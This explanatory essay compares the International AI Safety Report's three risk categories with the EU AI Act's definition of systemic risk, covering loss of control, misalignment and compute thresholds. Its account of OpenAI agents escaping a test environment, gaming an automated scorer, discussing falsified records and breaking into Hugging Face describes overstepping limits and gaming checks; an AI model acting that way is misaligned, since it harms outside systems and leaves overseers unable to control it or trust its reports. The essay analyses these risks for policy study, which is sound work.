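# Systemic risk, malfunction and misuse in the International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act

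## How the Report sorts the risks of AI into three kinds

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can manage that harm. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. All three editions sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning, and readers of both documents can easily confuse the two meanings.

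### Where the Report comes from

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023, where the countries present, the EU and the United Nations agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim results six months later, with contributions from 75 experts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100.

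Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its members in 2024, and the OECD joined them for the 2025 edition. Panel members comment on drafts, but the independent writers have full discretion over the text. Members could put their disagreement with the interim edition on record, and only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, did. He found the tone "excessively negative" and asked for more on human rights and on the effects of AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2025 reviewers from firms such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were also commenting.

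The Report covers only general-purpose AI, so its three categories leave out some of the risks people fear from AI. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so, and a system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and the ChatGPT app built around it is a system. The tasks may all lie within one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies. The Report excludes narrow AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, although Bengio acknowledges in the 2025 edition that narrow AI can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. The Report also excludes lethal autonomous weapons.

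The Report also recommends no policies. It summarises the evidence, notes where experts disagree and leaves the choices to governments. Bengio and colleagues add in 2026 that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action. The headings describe how harms arise and do not rank them.

### Intent, failure and wide deployment

The interim edition of the Report defines a risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm, citing a handbook from the Project Management Institute, a professional body. Engineers often multiply the probability by a measure of damage. The interim edition doesn't do this, and it would have been hard to do, since the edition describes quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI as very immature.

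Even without numbers, the definition explains some of the disagreement among experts. The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. Some experts consider it implausible and others likely. Bengio describes a further group who give it a modest likelihood but still want it taken seriously because the harm could be so great. By contrast, nobody doubts that people make fake sexual images and that victims suffer, but there are no reliable figures on how often this happens.

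A risk counts as malicious use, which the 2026 Report also calls misuse, if it comes from someone deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, criminals have used AI to clone voices and impersonate executives or relatives, and Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which company executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. The AI in such a fraud works properly, and the harm comes from the user's purpose.

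A malfunction occurs when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, even if no one intends harm. In an example from the interim edition, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a mock bar exam and outscored roughly nine in ten test-takers. Some lawyers took this as a reason to use the model in their work. This led to errors such as inaccurate legal citations, and the lawyers faced severe professional consequences. The exam result was a weaker guide to the model's performance in legal practice than they had thought.

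The Report calls the third kind of risk systemic. It covers harms that may occur without anyone intending them or any system malfunctioning. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) studied an online labour market before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to Bengio's summary of their findings, within four months the chatbot had cut the number of writing jobs posted there by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Nobody set out to hurt those writers, and ChatGPT had not malfunctioned. They lost work and income because many people found it useful and started using it.

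A single episode can meet all three of these tests, because one concerns a person's intent, another a machine's failure, and the third how widely a society has deployed AI.

### What "systemic" means here

"Systemic risks" is the least self-explanatory of the three headings, and the Report defined it late. The interim edition doesn't define it in either the section on systemic risks or the glossary. Its executive summary merely attributes these risks to the "widespread development and adoption" of general-purpose AI. Elsewhere, the interim edition uses the word more narrowly, for the risk that several banks could rely on one AI model, make similar decisions at the same moment and so destabilise a market. This is close to the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance, where trouble spreads through institutions that depend on one another. Copyright infringement, which the edition also lists under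 systemic risks, has little to do with that kind of contagion and fits only the looser sense of a problem that comes with mass adoption.

By January 2025, the International AI Safety Report had defined systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". It quotes this phrase from a 2024 web post (reference 636) by the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that also supplied staff for the Report's secretariat. The post, *Advancing the Field of Systemic AI Safety: Grants Open*, announces research funding, so the wording does not come from a law or a theory of risk. The definition is broad, and a funder has good reason to make it so.

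Systemic risks differ from the other two kinds because they depend on how many people build and use AI, and on who they are. Testing a single model in a laboratory might show whether it can write malware or whether it invents legal citations, but not how much electricity a whole industry will draw, or how far poorer countries will come to depend on a few richer ones for computing power. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, as the Report notes beside its definition.

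For 2026, Bengio and colleagues redefined systemic risks as "risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy. They dropped the clause about individual models and added "highly capable", so the category still covers the effects of mass use, but for a narrower group of systems.

### What each edition puts under each heading

| Heading | Bengio, interim edition, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
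|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
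| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research and development divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

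Between 2024 and 2025 the categories changed little except in their labels. The change from "dual-use science" (research that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends) to "biological and chemical attacks" was also one of substance, because the interim report had left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for lack of scientific work on them.

The 2026 edition keeps the four entries under malicious use, drops bias from malfunctions, and cuts systemic risks from six entries to two. One of the two is new and covers risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. They also report that "AI companion" apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of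 whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social engagement.

After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the new Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition covered and the new one does not.

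The global AI divide and market concentration no longer have their own sections, and the footnote does not mention them, but the edition still touches on both. According to a summary of recent developments, over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects.

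Thin evidence can't be the only reason risks were selected for the Report. Bengio and colleagues write that harms from AI-generated media now have robust empirical evidence behind them, yet the Report kept those harms and dropped bias, which is also well documented. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 summit and which Bengio and colleagues cite in support of the new focus, is a better guide to the selection. Its signatories associated the frontier of AI with misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and placed fairness, privacy, accountability and human rights among AI's broader impacts. The removal of bias and privacy from the Report closely follows that division. Labour markets are harder to account for, because they appear in neither group as Bengio and colleagues describe the Declaration.

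The shorter list is not evidence that the omitted risks have shrunk. The Report states that it aims to complement other assessments, and it names a new UN scientific panel as one place to address the broader concerns. The change also moved the Report away from what Seoighe asked for in 2024, when he called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

### Conditions that make other risks worse

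The Report's interim edition also lists cross-cutting risk factors, separately from the three headings. These are conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe, and they need not be harmful in themselves. The glossary gives the example of weak guardrails, which harm nobody until someone exploits them, for instance to carry out a cyberattack.

Seven of the factors are technical. Several of them limit what anyone can know about a system in advance. People use general-purpose AI in so many settings that no developer can test them all, developers barely understand how their models work inside, and methods for assessing risk are immature. Other factors concern how systems behave. Systems can act on goals that their developers never intended, and developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful outputs in every circumstance, partly because users find ways around the safeguards. A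 fault in a popular system can also spread around the world almost at once, because systems can gain users very quickly. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. The last technical factor is the effort to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Agents are a good example of a cross-cutting factor, because less human oversight makes accidents more likely, lets criminals automate more of their work, and makes loss of control a more serious prospect.

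The four societal factors concern companies and governments. One is competition. The Interim Report explains that a leading model costs a lot to develop but very little to supply to one more customer, so whoever has the best model can quickly capture a large share of the market. This gives every developer a reason to hurry. A company that commits to strict safety standards on its own may fall behind, and countries may loosen their rules to attract AI firms. The other three factors are regulation that lags behind the technology, opaque systems that make legal liability hard to establish, and the difficulty of tracking how developers train AI models and how people use them.

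The chapter on risks in the later editions no longer has this separate list. Much of its content seems to have moved to the chapters on risk management. Bengio has a section there on general challenges, split into technical and societal ones as before. The executive summary names many of the same problems: the breadth of uses, the poor understanding of models, the rise of agents and competitive pressure. Bengio and colleagues have a section on technical and institutional challenges, and they too warn that fast development can lead companies to put speed before safety.

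The 2024 edition listed competition between developers among the conditions that produce harm, while the later editions list it among the difficulties facing those who try to prevent harm. Both descriptions can be true, but someone who reads only the 2026 chapter on risks will find no heading for competition, even though it may raise the probability of nearly every risk in the chapter.

### Where the headings overlap

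Bengio and colleagues describe their categories as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. They write that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and that a risk may cut across several.

Some risks in the earlier editions also fit more than one kind. The 2025 edition listed privacy under systemic risks, but Bengio's summary of it begins with chatbots that leak sensitive data by accident, which sounds like a malfunction, and then turns to malicious actors who use AI to infer private facts about particular people, which is clearly malicious use. The interim edition's section on cyber offence includes a warning about coding assistants that introduce security flaws with no attacker involved. Sexual deepfakes appear under both fake content and privacy. The discussion of market concentration includes the possibility that a few companies or governments might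 deliberately use AI for manipulation and control.

The scheme is still useful because a fraud squad, a product safety engineer and a labour ministry need different kinds of evidence, and the headings help each of them find it. But because the categories overlap, the number of entries under each heading is not a reliable measure of where the danger lies, and a risk listed under one heading may have more than one cause.

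### Two other ways to sort the same risks

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had proposed a similar-looking division into accidents, misuse and structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), though the resemblance does not establish that the Report drew on it. They argued that talk of accidents and misuse tends to stop at the last step before the harm, where a system misbehaved or a person abused it. A structural view also considers the conditions that led there. For example, if AI helped a country to locate its rival's nuclear missiles, the rival might feel pressure to strike first, although nobody had misused the technology and nothing had malfunctioned. Accidents and misuse correspond roughly to the Report's malfunctions and malicious use, but structure matches systemic risk much less well. The Report's systemic category collects outcomes, such as lost jobs, whereas structure is a kind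 of cause that can also lie behind accidents and misuse. Competition that tempts developers to neglect safety is a typical structural concern, and the interim report placed it among the risk factors, outside all three of its categories.

The other, much more recent alternative is to sort by domain, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, did in its preliminary report of July 2026. This groups effects by the area of life in which they occur, not by how they come about. Under "information", for instance, a forged video, a chatbot's unintended error about an election and the decline of a local newspaper could all appear together, whereas the Report's scheme would separate them. Officials responsible for one field may find grouping by domain handier, because they can see everything that affects their field in one place. It is less helpful to someone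 deciding whether to pursue a criminal, repair a product or prepare for the consequences of a technology that works as intended.

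## Why loss of control is filed under malfunctions

Every edition of the Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, along with failures such as chatbots inventing legal citations. This fits scenarios in which an AI system undermines human oversight although nobody wanted it to. Other scenarios look more like misuse or systemic risk, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers classifies loss of control as a systemic risk.

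### Three definitions

In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio described loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly doing harm. He attributed this partly to social pressure to hand decisions to AI and partly to the limits of techniques for steering an AI system's behaviour.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report no longer used the word "society" in its definition of loss of control. It defined the term as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It also defined control, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. The definition of loss of control therefore has two parts that can be checked separately: whether anyone still has that ability, and whether there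 is a clear way to get it back.

Bengio and colleagues kept the first part in 2026 but changed the second, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A case can therefore meet one definition and not the other. Suppose an AI system had copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries, and engineers could remove it only by shutting down much of the internet. There would be a clear path to regaining control, but it would be extremely costly, so the case would meet the 2026 definition and arguably not the 2025 one. If instead nobody knew how to stop a system for a week, and it then turned out to have an off switch, the case would arguably meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one.

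### How likely the experts thought it

In 2024 Bengio reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the day posed no significant risk of this kind because they weren't capable enough, and experts still agreed on that in January 2025. Both statements describe models that developers have long since surpassed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported "early signs" of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would allow loss of control. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but the length of task they could manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That assessment was also soon outdated, as five months later agents at OpenAI kept up a joint hacking effort for days.

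Experts remain split over loss of control of future systems, but each edition describes the split differently. The middle group considered the risk "low-likelihood" in the 2024 edition and of "modest" likelihood in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, one that finds the scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to merit attention given the stakes.

It is unclear whether the change from "low" to "modest" reflects new evidence or a different word for the same opinions. None of the three accounts gives a probability for loss of control, and Bengio noted in 2024 that researchers had no agreed method for estimating one.

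### Two conditions, and later a third

The 2025 edition sets two conditions for the scenarios that researchers discuss most. AI systems must have capabilities that would let them undermine human control, and some must use them to do so.

Bengio lists ten such capabilities. They include deception, persuasion, hacking, self-replication and "situational awareness", which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough. That also depends on the system's surroundings, since it would need greater capabilities to overcome better safeguards and lesser ones if it had access to critical infrastructure.

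The second condition matters because a system could have all ten capabilities and never use them against its overseers. A system might use them this way because a person told it to, but researchers worry more often that it will be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend.

One cause of misalignment is goal misspecification, where training rewards the wrong thing. In one study that Bengio describes, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained fake quotations that the raters took for real. Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin,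 the system still went to the old spot.

The argument that an AI system with a wrong goal would resist control is theoretical. Most goals are harder to achieve if an overseer might interfere, so a capable system with almost any goal has an incentive to prevent interference. For example, a machine built only to fetch coffee would do better if nobody could switch it off. Some mathematical models support the argument, but Bengio points out that key ones wrongly assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. Many also depend on the idea that AI systems have "goals", which researchers can't yet observe directly. The models are better evidence that AI systems could undermine control than that they are likely to.

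Bengio and colleagues added a third condition in 2026, the deployment environment. They consider whether an AI works with critical systems, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to escape control than an agent with access to cloud computing. This makes loss of control look less like purely a machine fault, because people decide where to deploy AI, and competition may push them to spend less on safeguards.

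### Only one kind is plainly a malfunction

A diagram in the 2025 edition distinguishes kinds of loss of control by whether the AI systems actively undermine human control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed them to.

Loss of control fits under malfunctions when AI systems undermine control without anyone asking them to. A misaligned system that resists shutdown is a clear example, and researchers have given this kind of case the most attention.

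Loss of control can also be deliberate. Bengio suggests that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person could tell a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore later orders. The system would then be following its instructions, so "malfunction" is an awkward label. If the person wanted to cause harm, this is misuse. But some AI researchers have argued that humanity should give way to superior AI, and Bengio and colleagues add that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. "Malicious use" is also an awkward label for someone who frees an AI out of sympathy, with no wish to hurt anyone.

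In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and the decisions become too complex, opaque or fast to check, or people come to trust the systems so much that they stop checking. A company might delegate more than it would like because its rivals have already done so. The systems don't resist control, every one of them could be working as designed, and nobody needs to intend harm. The loss of control would then result from widespread deployment, which is how the Report defines a systemic risk.

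The 2026 edition partly accepts this. In a footnote, it limits its account of loss of control to the active kind and says that its section on human autonomy, which is under systemic risks, partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind.

### Catastrophes in which nothing breaks down

The caption to the 2025 diagram mentions a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made this distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, typically through a takeover by AI far more capable than people. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer networks, economic disruption and loss of trust build up and aggravate one another, until society is so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

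The main objection to the accumulative account is that societies repair themselves. Voters, courts, regulators and engineers react to harms as they appear, and many problems that built up over long periods have ended in reform. To cause an existential catastrophe, the harms would have to compound faster than institutions could respond, and the damage would have to be permanent. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis allows for this because several of the harms weaken those institutions. There is little evidence either way on whether the harms would weaken institutions enough to prevent repair.

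Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more specifically in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. The effects would spread from one area to another. For instance, companies that grew rich with few employees could use their money to influence politics, and governments that drew most of their revenue from such companies could more easily ignore their citizens. People could eventually lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever seized power.

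Critics can reasonably ask why people with obedient AI systems would let this happen, since they could ask the AI to warn them of the trend and help them reverse it. On this view, permanent disempowerment requires either AI that doesn't do what people want or a small group that takes power for itself, and both are familiar dangers that need no new theory. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a firm or country that insists on keeping people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't, so people might see the problem and still fail to act together. If the dispute is about how well people can coordinate, "malfunction" is an odd category for this risk.

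The 2026 entry on human autonomy is mostly about individuals and covers these accounts only slightly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort. The entry discusses society as a whole mainly in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. There, Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that individual effects could add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. The second idea is very close to Kasirzadeh's. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say methods for measuring such effects are lacking.

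Gradual disempowerment fits the entry even less well, since it could happen to a population whose critical thinking was unimpaired. Unfamiliarity can't explain the brief treatment, because the writing group for the 2026 edition included Kasirzadeh, as well as Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Direct cause or amplifier

The Report (Bengio, 2025) says that some experts take seriously the possibility that loss of control could leave humanity marginalised or even extinct, and compares this with the way human control of the environment has threatened other species. It adds that researchers have described the pathways to such outcomes only "in broad strokes".

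He also argues, in both 2024 and 2025, that loss of control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, and almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. This is good evidence that something can be impossible to recall and still be tolerable. It is less reassuring about advanced AI, because an ordinary virus can't plan or work out a response to each countermeasure.

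The interim edition comes close to treating loss of control as an amplifier. Bengio writes there that a lack of control is "not intrinsically harmful" but greatly raises the risk of various harms, which is nearly the Report's definition of a risk factor. He also notes that the catastrophic scenarios usually involve capabilities such as hacking, persuasion or dangerous scientific work, which also raise concerns about malicious use. So even in the most direct scenario, an uncontrolled AI system would probably do damage in a way that a human attacker also could, such as through a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, except that nobody could call off the attack.

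Catastrophe could also happen without loss of control. The 2025 edition gives two examples: malicious use, and the single points of failure that arise when critical sectors all depend on a few AI systems. The Report therefore doesn't limit AI's role to either direct cause or amplifier, and disasters could fall under any of its three headings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes these as dangerous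 actions "that no human directed".

OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been set tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Some agents refused to take part. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

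The incident meets both of the 2025 edition's conditions, at least on this scale. The agents had several of the listed capabilities, including hacking and long-term planning, and used them to get past restrictions that people had imposed. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed falsifying the records of their actions, they aimed to fool the scorer and not their human overseers. The incident still counts even if the agents didn't "want" to escape human control, because Bengio defines the capabilities by what a system does and assumes nothing about humanlike thought behind it.

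It is harder to judge whether the agents were "outside of anyone's control", though oversight had certainly failed. One OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, staff closed off their access and wiped the board without realising its importance. By 8 July the agents had built another. OpenAI had monitors that could have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

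On the other hand, OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but for several days it didn't know there was a reason to. Bengio's definition of control requires both oversight and the ability to intervene, so arguably nobody had control of these agents during that time.

The last part of the definition is easier to apply, because there was a clear path to regaining control and people took it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July after a security alert, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity. The incident therefore does not meet the 2025 edition's definition of loss of control. It does not meet the 2026 definition either, because although OpenAI paused some training and delayed research, which was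 expensive, this was hardly the extreme cost that Bengio and colleagues describe. Consistent with this, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of loss-of-control incidents.

The incident was still a malfunction, of the active and unintended kind. OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which resembles goal misspecification. It also believes the agents had learned to cooperate in training where this was allowed, and kept doing so in settings where it wasn't. That is closer to misgeneralisation, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also identifies in the incident.

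The models' surroundings also affected their behaviour, as the 2026 edition's third condition would suggest. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the set-up and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Anthropic and then Meta looked for similar behaviour and found that their own models had also broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments. From Hugging Face's perspective, the episode was a cyberattack. The Report lists cyberattacks under malicious use, although this one had no malicious user.

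## What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

In the EU AI Act ("the Act"), "systemic risk" is a legal term that determines which models come under the strictest rules for general-purpose AI. It refers to large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including many that the Report would call misuse or malfunctions. The Report uses the same term for the broad effects of widespread AI use.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 with rules that depended on how risky an AI system was. The member states and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The final text came out in July 2024. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

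### The definition, part by part

The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines "risk" the same way the Report's interim edition does. Point 65 of the article sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that meets it today may not meet it in two years, even if its abilities stay the same. The word "specific" also narrows the definition. A chatbot's mistake about a pharmacy's opening hours has little to do with advanced capabilities, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. The risk from a model that can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software is a better candidate for systemic risk.

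The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable". Regulators therefore don't have to wait for the harm to happen. The harm may be to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general, a list so broad that few serious harms would fall outside it. The definition refers to the market because one aim of the Act is to keep the EU's single market working well.

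Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that develops a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products. For example, if a model had a hidden weakness that let attackers take over any agent running on it, hundreds of companies could unknowingly build that weakness into their products.

None of these conditions concerns intent or whether the AI worked properly. In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models or from others with an equivalent impact.

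### The examples in Recital 110

An EU law begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's edition, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

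The recital then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. One entry covers both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control that arise when AI does not follow human intent. Others are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example if AI makes weapons easier to develop
- help with cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
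- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

The chain reaction is the closest of these to what "systemic risk" means in finance, but it is only one example among many.

According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. They also depend on conditions such as the model's reliability and security, its autonomy, the tools it can use and whether someone could remove its guardrails. These conditions resemble the cross-cutting risk factors in the interim Report. Because the recital lists misuse as both a condition and a risk, it is better read as a list of concerns than as a classification.

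### A kind of risk and a class of models

The Act also uses the phrase "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as the name of a legal class. A model enters the class because of its capabilities or impact, and nobody has to show that it would cause a particular disaster. If its provider (the company that puts it on the market) later found that it gives no useful help with biological weapons, the model would still be in the class and the provider would still have to assess its other risks. Criminals could also do serious damage with a model outside the class, but its provider would not have the extra duties that come with the class.

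*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classed as having systemic risk. One is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that amount.

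The other way in is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns
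- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end users.

The law presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That meets only one of the seven criteria, and the European Commission still has to assess the model overall. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk if the model was cheap to train but very good at acting on its own.

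### Working out the training compute

Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Roughly two of the six operations go into running the token through the model, and four into calculating how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is:

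6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model belongs in the class. With the same training data, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

A model with 100 billion parameters would fall just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations. But this estimate may leave out some of the computation that counts towards the threshold. Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces with the annex, the total also includes computation used to generate synthetic data and for fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to improve a model. If these took another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the smaller model would be over the threshold too.

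Compute is a proxy for capability, and the recital describes it as only "one of the relevant approximations". It is useful because a company can estimate it before training begins, but two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

### How a provider can contest the classification

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

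When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It has to support this with evidence, and if the Commission finds that insufficient, the model stays classified as having systemic risk. A general argument that training compute is a poor guide to capability would probably not be enough, because the provider would have to show what is different about its own model.

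A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, if new reasons have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What providers must do

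All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

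A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers should evaluate a model before it first reaches the market and keep assessing its risks afterwards.

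### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which risks to test for or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and dated July 2025, gives more detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it covers the models, not the systems that companies build on them.

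Signatories must always assess four "specified" systemic risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

The first three have close counterparts in Recital 110, while harmful manipulation only partly overlaps with the disinformation risk mentioned there. The recital also mentions bias and privacy, which are not among the four risks.

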